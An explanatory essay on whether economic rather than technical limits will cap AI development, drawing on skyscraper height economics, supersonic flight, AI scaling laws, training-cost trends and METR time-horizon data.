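# Will economic limits, rather than technical ones, bound the development of advanced AI?

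## What does it mean to say that money, not engineering, will limit AI?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) spend money to make their systems more capable, and people disagree about what will end these improvements. An engineer may expect them to continue until nobody knows how to build a better system, while an economist may expect them to end sooner, when a better system would cost more than it earned. The economic view relies on a comparison with tall buildings, which usually stop well below the height engineers could reach because, beyond some point, another floor costs more than it brings in.

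An anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, wrote that limited demand had constrained passenger jets and skyscrapers. The comment apparently dates from around 20 October 2011, judging by its ID number. Most super-tall towers lose money, in the commenter's view, and builders have already reached the greatest height that makes economic sense. An AI at or above the human level would probably be "an economic disaster", like the Burj Khalifa, the record-breaking tower in Dubai. Having children already produces human intelligence far more cheaply. Anyone who wants more than human intelligence, the commenter argued, would do better to equip existing brains with digital assistants or implants than to engineer a new kind of mind.

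The commenter gave no figures and has no known standing in economics or AI, so the comment is useful only as a clear statement of the idea. Better-placed people have since made parts of the same argument. Willison (2024) quotes Jim Covello of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, who estimated that AI infrastructure would cost over $1 trillion to build in the next several years and asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. Covello also said that replacing low-wage workers with tremendously costly technology was the opposite of the earlier technology transitions he had seen in thirty years of following the industry.

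The comment leaves some of its steps unspoken. Filled in, the argument has four premises:

1. Each further gain in an AI system's capability costs much more than the gain before it.
2. The amount that buyers will pay for a more capable system rises slowly.
3. Buyers have cheaper substitutes, namely people, and people with tools.
4. Builders stop where the next improvement ceases to bring a profit.

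If all four hold, AI development will stop short of what engineers could achieve. Rising cost alone is not enough, since builders would carry on at almost any price if buyers' willingness to pay rose just as fast. The substitutes help explain why it might not, because an employer who can hire a person for a task has little reason to pay more than that person's wage for a machine that does it equally well. The premise about profit fails wherever a government or a rich enthusiast will pay for capability that never earns its cost back.

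### Technical, economic and legal limits

Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, distinguishes three limits on a technology in Works in Progress' *Why skyscrapers are so short* and illustrates them with the speed of cars. The first production car, the Benz Velo, reached only about 12 miles per hour, but no other car was faster, so buyers got nearly the best that anyone could make. By the 1940s the fastest production cars could exceed 100 miles per hour, and specially built test cars came close to 375. Yet the most popular car of 1952, the Buick Roadmaster, reached only 91. Potter argues that once a technology matures, manufacturers sell versions that perform below its physical limit because those versions are affordable.

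Governments also set speed limits, because fast cars endanger other people. In 1901, Connecticut limited cars in its cities to 12 miles per hour, when that year's most popular model, an Oldsmobile, could do about 20.

The same distinctions apply to AI. The technical limit is the most capable AI system anyone could build at a given time with unlimited money. The economic limit is the level of capability beyond which further improvement costs more than it returns to whoever pays for it. A legal limit is the most capable system the law allows people to build or use.

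The phrase "whoever pays for it" matters because the economic limit differs between builders. Another Hacker News user pointed out in reply that a tower can lose money and still raise the value of the land around it. The Saudi prince behind the planned Kingdom Tower owned much of the surrounding land and stood to profit from selling it, much as Google profits from advertising on products it gives away. A builder who collects such gains can afford to build higher than one who collects only rent. Ahlfeldt and Barr, who reviewed the economics of skyscrapers, also reject the common view that heights like the Burj Khalifa's are due to developers' egos rather than economic reasons. The commenter's comparison therefore rests on a case whose description as a "disaster" is disputed.

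The three ceilings are also connected. Potter describes the economic height of buildings as depending on the physical height, so that better construction methods raise both. Similarly, an engineer who finds a cheaper way to reach a given AI capability raises the economic limit even if buyers offer no more money. The phrase "money, not engineering" is imprecise in this respect, because engineering largely determines what a given sum of money can buy.

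Law and demand mix in a similar way in the commenter's other example, the passenger jet. The Progress Forum essay *to increase progress increase desire* includes a passage by Eli Dourado and Michael Kotrous, who observe that since 1973 manufacturers have made flying safer and cheaper but no faster, and that today's flights travel at less than half the speed of Concorde, the retired supersonic airliner. The essay itself attributes this to regulation, energy prices and weak consumer demand, the last of which is the commenter's explanation. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* blames the United States' ban on supersonic flight over land. Business jets fly 75% of their miles over land, and few buyers will pay extra for an aircraft that can use its speed only on the remaining quarter. Boom develops supersonic aircraft, so it has an interest in this account.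 But if the account is even partly right, the apparent lack of demand is partly an effect of law, and low spending on some AI capability could likewise have causes other than buyers' indifference to it.

A gap between the economic and technical limits is also common. Hardly any product on sale is the best that unlimited money could make, and AI systems are unlikely to be an exception. The commenter made the bolder claim that the economic limit on AI lies below the level of a human mind. An economic limit far above that level would satisfy the four premises equally well, but it would give little comfort to anyone who hopes that costs will keep AI modest. Much of the dispute is therefore about where the economic limit lies.

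### How the economic argument differs from technical scepticism

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that as scientists study the brain more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They also argued that nobody could write the software for a machine that surpasses human intelligence without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that conceptual breakthroughs do not arrive when forecasters predict them.

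The two kinds of doubt imply different outcomes for a builder with an unlimited budget. Such a builder would still have to wait for the necessary science if Allen and Greaves are right, but would succeed and waste the money if the Hacker News commenter is right.

The Burj Khalifa also appears in an argument for technical limits. Belshaw's *Scaling AI requires 'muddling through'* quotes a writer who thinks that training models like today's in data centres 10 or 100 times larger is like trying to build the Burj Khalifa out of brick and mortar. Brick can't scale to that height on any budget, so the tower needs a different material. The commenter, by contrast, objected only to the cost.

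Both doubts can be justified at once, and in practice they can be hard to tell apart. A developer's costs rise steeply when a method works poorly at large scale, but also when a sound method needs expensive inputs. The two cases differ in what would fix them, since a better method would solve the first problem, while the second would require cheaper inputs or richer buyers.

### The cost and value of one more step

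AI developers have two kinds of cost. Training cost is the one-time cost of producing a model, and most of it goes on computing. Running cost, or inference cost, is the cost of using the finished model, and it grows with every question users ask.

Economists judge an improvement by its marginal cost, the extra expense of making it, and its marginal value, the extra benefit it brings. Suppose a developer can choose among three models, each more capable than the last. The figures are invented.

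| Model | Training cost | Income after running costs | Profit | Extra cost of the step | Extra income from the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100m | $300m | $200m | – | – |
| B | $300m | $600m | $300m | $200m | $300m |
| C | $900m | $1,000m | $100m | $600m | $400m |

The step from A to B costs $200 million and earns $300 million. The step from B to C costs $600 million and earns only $400 million, so the developer stops at B, even though C would have made an overall profit of $100 million. An economic limit can therefore stop development at a profitable company. But a company that loses money overall, perhaps because of what it spent in earlier years, may still profit from the next step, so its losses are poor evidence that it has reached the limit.

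The same reasoning fits in one line. Let T stand for the training cost, v for what a buyer pays for one use of the model, r for the running cost of one use, and n for the number of uses. The developer's profit is

n × (v − r) − T

and, if the number of uses stays the same, a further step in capability pays as long as

n × (Δv − Δr) > ΔT

where Δ marks the change that the step brings. The left side is the marginal value of the step to the developer, after running costs, and the right side is its marginal cost. A ceiling appears only if the right side eventually overtakes the left and stays ahead of it. The commenter's premises about cost and demand amount to a prediction that this will happen. They leave out n, which multiplies whatever each use gains, and a large enough n can justify a costly step for which each buyer would pay only a little more.

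Unlike a building's height, which can be counted in floors, AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers use several measures. Loss is the size of a model's errors when it predicts text, so lower is better. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of problems that a model solves. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Cost can climb steeply against one measure and gently against another, so a claim that capability is getting expensive means little without a stated measure. The stopping rule avoids this problem because it compares dollars with dollars. For the three models in the table, the developer would choose B whether the improvement from A to B counted as two points on a test or as a doubling of the time horizon.

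### Limits on capability, on use and on speed

People who say that economics will hold AI back may mean that nobody will build systems beyond a certain capability, that few people will use the most capable systems, or that AI will improve more slowly. The three claims require different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

The commenter asked why anyone would build a human-level machine at all, so the claim was about a cap on capability. The examples, Concorde and the Burj Khalifa, fit a cap on use better. Airlines flew Concorde at more than twice the speed of today's airliners, and the Burj Khalifa stands 828 metres high. Economics kept such aircraft and towers rare but did not stop people from building the first ones. Similarly, one company or government might build a human-level AI at a loss while most employers went on hiring people. That would be a weaker result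 than the commenter wanted, and its importance would depend on how much a single system could do, since software, unlike a tower, can be copied.

Covello's question is also mainly about use. Even a very capable system will go unused for many tasks if running it costs more than hiring cheap labour, and its developer may then fail to recover the cost of training it. Limited use can in turn limit capability, because investors who see too few paying customers have less reason to fund the next model. This doesn't have to happen, since running costs may fall enough to make a system affordable for tasks where it was once too expensive, even if its capabilities stay the same.

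A brake on speed is different because it delays a capability without ruling it out. Allen and Greaves argued that progress would be slower than the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had forecast. He expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its opening years. In the extract in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves say they expect the growth of complexity to end one day, because the brain is a finite set of neurons that obeys physical principles. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* finds a gap in such arguments about pace, because without a measured rate of progress, nobody can tell whether slow progress toward a distant goal will miss a particular date.

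Economic limits would slow AI through financing. If each step costs several times as much as the last, developers will need longer to raise the money or will wait for computing to become cheaper, so capability will keep rising, but more slowly. This argument has the same gap that AI Impacts found, because a steep rise in cost could lead to either a permanent halt or a delay of a few years. Determining which would require figures for how fast costs rise, how fast computing gets cheaper and how much more buyers will pay.

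## Why do tall buildings stop where they do?

Adding a floor to a tall building means changing the floors beneath it. The new floor needs lifts, pipes and structural support, and most of these run the full height of the building, so beyond a certain height each extra floor costs more than the last. Tenants pay only slightly more to be higher up, so a developer who wants a profit eventually stops adding floors.

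### What an extra floor costs

An office tower needs enough lifts for the busiest time of day, usually around noon. A taller tower holds more people, so it needs more lift shafts. Every shaft to the upper floors passes through the lower ones and takes up space that the owner could have let. As Works in Progress explains, double-decker lifts and transfer floors save some shafts, but a taller building still gives a larger share of its space to lift shafts. The Skyscraper Museum's *Economic Height* describes lifts as "by far the greatest price of extra height", mainly because of the lost space.

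*The Economics of Skyscrapers* (Ahlfeldt and Barr, 2020) estimates that, for a given total floor area, usable area falls by 0.05% for each 1% increase in height (an elasticity of 0.05). A building twice as tall therefore has about 3% less usable space.

Resisting wind is the other large expense. If nothing else about a building changes, the weight it must carry grows in proportion to its height, the bending force of the wind grows with the square of the height, and the sway grows with the fourth power. Doubling the height would therefore make the sway sixteen times as great. Stronger concrete helps carry weight but does little to reduce sway, because stiffness depends more on a building's mass and shape than on the strength of its materials.

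Builders deal with the wind by adding structure. In the late 1920s, according to the Skyscraper Museum, structural steel cost about $0.95 per square foot of a 30-storey building and $1.35 per square foot of a 65-storey one. Ahlfeldt and Barr think that above about 15 storeys, steadying the building is arguably the main reason each further floor costs more. The museum's ranking of lifts above wind bracing can still be right, because it includes the rent an owner loses as well as the construction bill.

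Smaller costs add to these. Water needs higher pressure to reach the upper floors, ventilation systems have to handle stronger winds, and workers and materials take longer to get to the top during construction. Engineers know how to solve all these problems at the heights developers usually consider, so developers stop because of the cost of the solutions.

### Clark and Kingston's Manhattan block

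In 1930 the economist W. C. Clark and the architect J. L. Kingston published *The Skyscraper*, arguably the first detailed study of how high a developer should build. They defined a building's economic height as the height that gives the highest return on the money invested, including land. The American Institute of Steel Construction, whose industry stood to gain from taller buildings, paid for the study. According to Barr (2018), the study was meant to show that the towers then rising in Manhattan were not "freak" buildings but had a reasonable economic basis.

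Clark and Kingston imagined developing a 200-by-405-foot plot opposite Grand Central Terminal. Architects drew plans for eight possible office buildings, from 8 to 75 storeys high, and a team that included engineers, construction experts and letting agents helped work out what each would cost and earn. The return was one year's net income, with every office occupied, divided by the total cost of the land and building (Barr and Ahlfeldt, 2020, *Data, Notes, and References for Blog Post on the Economics of the Empire State Building*).

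The 8-storey building returned 4.22% a year with land at $200 per square foot, according to *Skyscrapers of 75 Storeys*, a 1929 report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press. Barr and Ahlfeldt (2020) give 10.25% for the 63-storey building, the highest return of the eight plans, and 10.06% for the 75-storey one. The Ashburton Guardian (1930) reported 8.5% for a building of middling height. It put that building at 34 storeys, but its storey counts are doubtful because it also gave the lowest building ten storeys instead of eight. Clark expected returns to disappear at 130 storeys, an extrapolation well beyond the tallest plan.

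The low building did badly because the land cost about $16 million regardless of height, and the rent from eight floors could not cover that as easily as the rent from 63. Construction cost per square foot, excluding land, was lowest at 22 storeys. Above that height, each square foot cost more to build, but the land cost was spread over more floors, and the return kept improving up to 63 storeys. When Clark doubled the assumed land price to $400 per square foot, the height with the best return rose to 75 storeys.

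The annual return also changed very little near the economic height of 63 storeys. Building 75 storeys instead would have lowered it by only 0.19 percentage points, so an owner who wanted a taller building for another reason, such as prestige, could have had one with little financial loss.

Barr points out that the study covered a single hypothetical site, an unusually large plot in the centre of midtown, and that the property boom of the late 1920s may have inflated the rents and land values it used. If so, 63 storeys was too high even for that plot.

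Engineers thought buildings could go much higher. Clark and Kingston speculated that a steel-framed building could reach a mile (5,280 feet) if structure were the only limit. Their 63-storey building would have stood roughly 800 feet high, less than a sixth of that. A more recent handbook, cited in Works in Progress, puts the limit for a steel frame at perhaps 10,000 feet if it carries only its own weight, and half that if it must also resist sideways forces.

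The height limit is lower for a building that people can use. The Ashburton Guardian reported that Clark and Kingston put the physical limit at about 150 storeys, or two-fifths of a mile, because taller buildings would need lift cables that were too heavy and cars too fast for passengers' ears. That is about 2.4 times the economic height, a much smaller gap than for the mile-high frame. Cable weight is still a problem. Barr (2020) quotes an estimate that the cable makes up almost 70% of a lift's weight in very tall buildings, and describes lighter carbon-fibre ropes and ropeless magnetic lifts as ways to overcome it.

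### A formula for the best height

Clark and Kingston had to cost each building separately. Ahlfeldt and Barr (2021), in a revised version of *The Economics of Skyscrapers*, derive the best height from a few quantities:

- S is the height of the building in storeys.
- a is the rent for a unit of space on the lowest floor.
- ω (omega) is the rent elasticity, the percentage by which rent rises when a floor is 1% higher up.
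- c is the cost of constructing a unit of space in a one-storey building.
- θ (theta) is the cost elasticity, the percentage by which the cost of each unit of space rises when the building is 1% taller.

Rent and construction cost have to cover the same period, so we can read *a* as the value of the rent over the building's life.

Space on floor s earns a × s^ω. Adding up the rent from the bottom of the building to the top gives a × S^(1+ω) / (1+ω). Each unit of space costs c × S^θ to build, and there are S floors of it, so construction costs c × S^(1+θ). If r is the price of the land, the developer's profit is

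a × S^(1+ω) / (1+ω) − c × S^(1+θ) − r

A little extra height brings in a × S^ω and costs c × (1+θ) × S^θ. The factor 1+θ is there because extra height makes all the floors more expensive, including those below. Profit is greatest where the extra rent equals the extra cost, which happens at the height

S* = (a / (c(1+θ)))^(1/(θ−ω))

This is a maximum only if θ is greater than ω. If rents rose faster with height than costs, every floor beyond some height would add to profit, and the developer would have no financial reason to stop.

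The best height in Ahlfeldt and Barr's model does not depend on the land price r, whereas Clark and Kingston's best height rose with the price of land. The results differ because Ahlfeldt and Barr's developer wants the most profit in dollars, and the land costs the same however tall the building is. Clark and Kingston's developer wants the highest percentage return, so expensive land makes it worth adding floors to spread the cost. The two methods give the same height if competition between developers pushes up the price of land until it absorbs all the profit, as it does in Ahlfeldt and Barr's model. High rents then cause both the tall buildings and the expensive land.

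Ahlfeldt and Barr estimated θ by comparing construction costs per unit of floor space across a worldwide sample of buildings, controlling for country and decade. The elasticity was about 0.1 for buildings of up to nine floors, 0.25 for tall offices and 0.56 for tall residential towers. Doubling the height therefore raises the cost per square metre by about 19% for a tall office building and about 47% for a tall residential tower. The difference may be because flats need more windows and bathrooms than offices.

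They estimated ω by comparing floors within the same building. Office rents in New York rose with height at an elasticity of about 0.03, and flat prices in New York and Chicago at about 0.07. A floor twice as high up is therefore worth only about 2% more as an office and 5% more as a flat. Costs rise faster than rents for both kinds of building, so both have an economic height.

For example, suppose that an office developer faces Ahlfeldt and Barr's elasticities of 0.25 and 0.03, and that a is 3.11 times c, a ratio chosen to make 63 storeys the best height. The amounts below are multiples of the cost of a one-storey building on the same plot.

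| Height in storeys | Rent from one more floor | Cost of one more floor | Profit before paying for land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 15 |
| 30 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 30 |
| 63 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 38 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 30 |

Now suppose a new construction method cuts c by 10%. The exponent 1/(θ−ω) is about 4.5, so the best height rises by about 60%, from 63 storeys to 102. The effect is so large because the extra rent and extra cost of adding a storey both change slowly with height, so a small shift in either one greatly changes the height at which they are equal.

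The 60% figure is sensitive to the inputs, however. Ahlfeldt and Barr's own simulations use a cost elasticity of 0.5 for offices, at which a 10% saving raises the best height by only 25%. They also cite a study of several American cities by Liu and colleagues (2018), which estimated the rent elasticity for offices at 0.086 in one set of data and 0.189 in another. With the higher estimate and a cost elasticity of 0.25, the same 10% saving would make the best height more than five times as great, which is hard to believe. The formula treats the cost elasticity, θ, as constant, but it increases with height and can exceed 1 for the very tallest towers, so a real developer would run into rising costs much sooner. The cost data are also thin, since the database lacks construction costs for about 85% of its buildings. The direction of the effect is more secure than its size. At heights where the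 gap between θ and the rent elasticity, ω, is well below 1, a given percentage saving raises the best height by a larger percentage.

The same could be true of AI. If its cost rises only slightly faster than what buyers will pay as it becomes more capable, a modest saving could raise the economic limit a lot.

### How the limit has moved

Until the late nineteenth century, ordinary buildings rarely had more than five or six storeys. People had to climb stairs, so upper floors rented for less than lower ones, which would make ω negative in the formula. Masonry walls also had to be thicker at the bottom to carry the weight above. The 16-storey Monadnock Building in Chicago, one of the last skyscrapers with load-bearing masonry, has walls six feet thick at its base.

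Steel frames lowered the cost of building tall, and lifts raised the rent that upper floors could earn. A steel frame carries the weight of a building without thick walls, and the price of steel fell from $170 per ton in 1867 to $32 in 1884. Once lifts made the upper floors easy to reach, tenants began to pay extra for the views and the quiet. New York's tallest building stood 279 feet high in 1890 and 1,250 feet high in 1930. Barr estimates that the extra cost of adding another floor in Manhattan averaged about 7% between 1900 and 1920, and about 3% between 1921 and 1931.

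In the 1960s engineers began placing columns close together around the outside of a tower and joining them with horizontal beams, so that the building acted as a stiff tube. The theory was already familiar, but engineers needed mainframe computers to test it before they could rely on it. Tube structures needed less steel for a given volume, and developers used them for the World Trade Center in New York and the 440-metre Sears Tower in Chicago.

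Ahlfeldt and Barr find that the height of the tallest building completed each year grew by an average of 1.3% a year over 120 years, a nearly fivefold increase. They also estimate, tentatively, that the cost elasticity fell by about 2% a year during the twentieth century. They had few historical records of construction costs, so they inferred this from how building heights in New York and Chicago responded to land prices. In an earlier simulation, lowering the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.45 made buildings in the city centre more than 50% taller.

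In Works in Progress, Potter argues that the economic height has changed little since the early twentieth century. The planners of the Empire State Building calculated in about 1929 that 75 storeys would be best, and about eighty years later developers suggested a maximum of 70 for One World Trade Center. Barr likewise notes that One Vanderbilt, an office tower across the street from Clark and Kingston's imaginary plot, has 58 storeys, five fewer than they recommended.

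These observations conflict less than they appear to, because Ahlfeldt and Barr's trend follows the tallest new building anywhere in the world, while Potter's examples are Manhattan offices. Record heights are a poor guide to ordinary ones. According to Barr, developers completed 4,162 skyscrapers of at least 150 metres between 1960 and 2017, of which 68% were under 200 metres and only 23 buildings reached 400 metres. Regulations also limit heights in Manhattan. Works in Progress cites a 2005 study by Glaeser and colleagues, who found that space there cost about twice as much as adding it by building another floor would have. This gave developers a reason to build higher, and the researchers concluded that regulations were stopping them. The heights of recent Manhattan buildings may therefore understate how far the economic limit has risen.

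The speed of passenger aircraft has been limited for longer. Concorde carried about 100 passengers at roughly 1,350 miles per hour and flew for airlines from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service. Today's long-haul jets cruise at around 560 miles per hour, use far less fuel per passenger and often carry 300 people or more. If airliner speeds had grown by 1.3% a year, like the height of the tallest buildings, they would have nearly doubled over the past fifty years. The ban on supersonic flight over land may explain part of the lack of growth.

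### Did the Empire State Building lose money?

The Hacker News commenter claimed that most super-tall towers lose money. The Empire State Building was long the standard example. It opened in May 1931, during the Great Depression, and was so empty that people called it the "Empty State Building". By 1936, the Wall Street Journal reported that rents around Grand Central had fallen about 60% from their 1928–29 level.

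Its developers could not have foreseen this, so Barr and Ahlfeldt first asked whether the project made sense in 1929. Using the developers' own forecasts of rents and running costs, they calculated a return of 9.54% a year, not far below the 10.25% for Clark and Kingston's best building. That calculation uses the $24.7 million that construction eventually cost. With the $34 million the developers had expected to spend, the return would have been 7.9%, but neither figure includes income from the observation deck.

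Ahlfeldt and Barr then used archives and company reports to reconstruct what the building actually earned up to 2009, when a major renovation began. They compared this with a portfolio of shares that started at the same value. The building returned 5.4% a year over the risk-free rate, and the shares returned 4.3%. The shares were worth more at the end, because the calculation assumes the structure had lost all its value by then. But the building had produced more income in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, and money received earlier is worth more. Ahlfeldt and Barr estimate that the return would have exceeded 8% without the bad conditions of the 1930s and 1940s.

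The Empire State Building, the most famous loss-making skyscraper, turned out to be a good investment for anyone who could wait. That doesn't prove its height was right, since the top floors may still have cost more than they earned. Barr and Ahlfeldt concede that the tower was probably "economically too tall" even by the standards of 1929. An earlier developer had planned a 50-storey building for the same site, with about two million square feet of space. The Empire State Building's plans provided 2.08 million square feet of rentable space, so the extra storeys added little room for tenants.

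The extra height did earn money in other ways. In 2017, 3.9 million visitors paid $124 million to go up to the observation deck, and the broadcasting antenna on the roof also brings in income. Barr and Ahlfeldt think the final design was probably more profitable in the long run than the plainer office building the developers first considered. Few other towers could repeat this, since much of the income depends on the building's fame.

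One building is not enough to show whether most super-tall towers lose money. Ahlfeldt and Barr found that in most cities the height of the second-tallest building is a good predictor of the height of the tallest, which suggests that ordinary economic forces explain all but a few extreme towers, such as the Burj Khalifa. But height is only indirect evidence of profit. To test profitability directly, researchers would need the revenues, land costs and construction costs of individual towers, and developers tend to keep their costs private.

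## How fast does the cost of AI rise with its capability?

Ahlfeldt and Barr could express the rising cost of height as one elasticity because people agree on how to measure a building's height. The closest equivalent in AI is a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's errors to the amount of computing used to train it. Scaling laws make further progress look extremely expensive, but other measures of the same models make it look affordable. Whether the commenter's premise about rising costs holds therefore depends on what counts as a gain.

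### Equal gains for multiplied spending

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, over a huge body of text. Its loss is higher when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this scaling law:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here L is the loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. No amount of computing can remove the 1.7, because human writing is partly unpredictable. More computing can shrink the rest, which is called the reducible loss.

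Doubling the computing, C, multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.155), or about 0.9, a reduction of about a tenth. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 87, times as much computing, or about 100 times as much if the exponent is rounded to 0.15. The table below applies the formula at a fixed price of 10^17 operations per dollar, as Gundlach and colleagues assume.

| Training cost | Operations | Reducible loss | Improvement on the row above |
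|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10^20 | 0.850 | – |
| $100,000 | 10^22 | 0.416 | 0.434 |
| $10 million | 10^24 | 0.204 | 0.212 |
| $1 billion | 10^26 | 0.100 | 0.104 |

The last step costs $990 million and improves the loss by less than a quarter as much as the first, which costs $99,000.

These figures depend heavily on the exponent, which researchers estimate from experiments. A 2020 scaling law had an exponent of 0.057, at which halving the reducible loss would take about 190,000 times as much computing. For one family of image classifiers, the exponent is 0.35, and halving the error takes only about seven times as much. Although error falls as a power of computing in each case, a developer could afford the next halving for the image classifiers but not under the 2020 law.

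### What a training run costs

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts, put the cost of the largest current training runs at about $500 million and forecast a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. At that rate, the cost of a $500 million run would rise to $1.75 billion after one year and about $6 billion after two, which fits the report's range.

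Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of the year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures cover the company's total computing spending, not just one training run, but that spending grew about fourfold a year, close to the growth rate of training costs.

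The amount of computing developers use for training grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. Their spending on it grew more slowly because chips became cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume in *Meek Models*, developers must spend about 3.6 times as much each year to increase their computing fivefold.

### Does outspending everyone else pay?

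In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues use their scaling law to compare two developers who both start with $1,000. The "meek" developer spends $1,000 on every new model, while the leader spends 3.6 times as much each year as the year before. Both benefit from cheaper chips and from better algorithms, which make each operation 2.8 times as effective every year. Effective computing, the number of operations adjusted for better algorithms, therefore grows about fourfold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the leader.

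The leader's advantage in loss over the meek developer grows at first, peaking at 0.20 after about 3.3 years, when the leader is spending about $70,000 per model. After ten years the gap has shrunk to 0.09, even though the leader is spending about $340 million per model, 340,000 times as much as the meek developer. By then the leader has removed nearly all the reducible loss, while the meek developer is still improving quickly thanks to better chips and algorithms.

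This would mean that a developer with the best model can charge extra for it only briefly. A buyer who finds that model too expensive can hire a person instead, but can also use a cheaper model that is nearly as good, an option the Hacker News commenter did not mention.

Gundlach and colleagues tested the idea against real models, with mixed results. On a general-knowledge test, the gap between the best score overall and the best score among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed sharply. When they grouped models by size instead of price, as a rough proxy for training cost, the gap appeared to stay constant or grow.

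The model also makes the strong assumptions that all developers share the same improvements in algorithms and that every AI system learns by imitating a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain what happens when systems learn from AI-generated text or by reinforcement learning, practising tasks and receiving rewards for success. Such systems can acquire skills that human text doesn't teach, so there may be no common floor for the leader to reach. By contrast, the gap would follow almost the same path even if the leader's spending stopped growing after five years.

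The biggest doubt is whether a small gap in loss means a small gap in anything buyers care about. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with a 5% chance of error, which of two models predicts it better. The observer needs about 2.65 tokens divided by the gap in loss, which is 13 tokens when the gap is largest and 30 tokens after ten years. The researchers cite this increase as evidence that the models become hard to tell apart. But 30 tokens is about two sentences, and people use AI to write long reports and programs, where a small disadvantage on each token could add up.

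### The answer depends on the measure

The same three researchers and two colleagues took up this problem a year later in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that the meek developer eventually catches up on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score, which can't exceed 100%.

On a measure without an upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of computing. Suppose the leader's computing grows 14-fold a year and the meek developer's fourfold. Their logarithms then grow linearly, by about 2.6 and 1.4 a year, so the leader's logarithm eventually becomes almost twice as large and stays that way. Taking the logarithm again turns this fixed ratio into a fixed difference, so the leader keeps a constant lead on a measure that grows like log log C. Few measures grow more slowly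 than that. If a measure grows like a positive power of C, however small, the leader's advantage increases forever.

The same skill can be measured on a scale with an upper limit or on one without. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks. The other wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible. The first engineer will eventually see little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, because neither can make fewer than zero mistakes. The second may always want the more expensive model.

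A model's success rate on single steps is closely related to the length of the tasks it can complete. Suppose a task takes n steps, a model fails at each step with probability ε, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of success is (1 − ε)^n, so the longest task the model has a 50% chance of completing is about 0.69/ε steps. That is about 69 steps for a model that fails at 1% of steps, and 138 for one that fails at 0.5%. Raising the success rate per step by half a percentage point, from 99% to 99.5%, therefore doubles the length of task the model can complete.

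Fogelson and colleagues projected both measures forward from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, assuming that a developer with a fixed budget could match GPT-4 at that date. Their assumptions imply that, ten years later, the fixed-budget model would complete 99.7% of tasks that take a person four minutes, and the frontier model would complete practically all of them. The longest tasks that the fixed-budget model could complete half the time would take a person about 67 hours, compared with about 14,000 hours for the frontier model. Both comparisons follow from the same trend, though Fogelson and colleagues describe the results as stylised estimates rather than forecasts.

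Chess shows that a leader's advantage can stop mattering to some buyers. Engines may keep getting stronger with many more orders of magnitude of computing, but a cheap smartphone can already beat any human, so only a buyer who wants to beat other engines has a reason to pay for more. In a winner-take-all contest, even a tiny lead could be worth paying for.

### Error and time horizon compared

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that they complete with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software. The horizon doubled about every seven months over the longer record, a factor of 3.3 a year. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, a factor of eight a year, which is faster than the fivefold yearly growth in computing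 used for training.

This table compares the cost of one step on each measure, using the growth rates from *Meek Models*. The middle column shows the extra computing the step would need if algorithms did not improve. The last column shows how much the leaders' training spending would rise while they made the step, given better algorithms and cheaper chips.

| Step | Extra computing with unchanged algorithms | Rise in training spending |
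|---|---|---|
| Halve the reducible loss | 87 times | 8.6 times |
| Double the time horizon, at the seven-month pace | 4.7 times | 2.1 times |
| Double the time horizon, at the four-month pace | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |

Each step down in error costs many times as much as the last, but cost rises no more steeply with time horizon than it does with the height of a building. Ahlfeldt and Barr estimate that doubling the height of a tall office building multiplies its total construction cost by about 2.4. At the four-month pace, a dollar of training buys more than twice as much time horizon each year as it did the year before, even though total spending keeps rising. Better algorithms account for part of this gain, and without them a doubling would cost noticeably more in both of the lower rows.

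The figures for time horizon are rougher than those for error. The four-month pace covers a short period and may not last. More seriously, the calculation credits the whole gain to training, but the scaling law predicts much slower growth. If a model's error rate on each step falls in proportion to its reducible loss, as Fogelson and colleagues suggest, doubling the time horizon should take about 90 times the computing. With effective computing growing 14-fold a year, the horizon would grow by only about 50% a year. The time horizons METR measured have grown several times faster, so something other than larger training runs of the old kind must have contributed.

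Reasoning models are the most likely cause of the acceleration in AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to these models. Developers use reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem at length before answering. This extra reasoning also costs money every time someone uses the model, and a comparison of training costs leaves out that expense.

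Neither measure shows what a step is worth. An employer might gain little from an AI that can work for 16 hours instead of eight, or a great deal if 16 hours is long enough to finish a project. Fogelson and colleagues call the revenue from AI systems "a singularly important metric" because developers can keep increasing their spending only if revenue keeps up.

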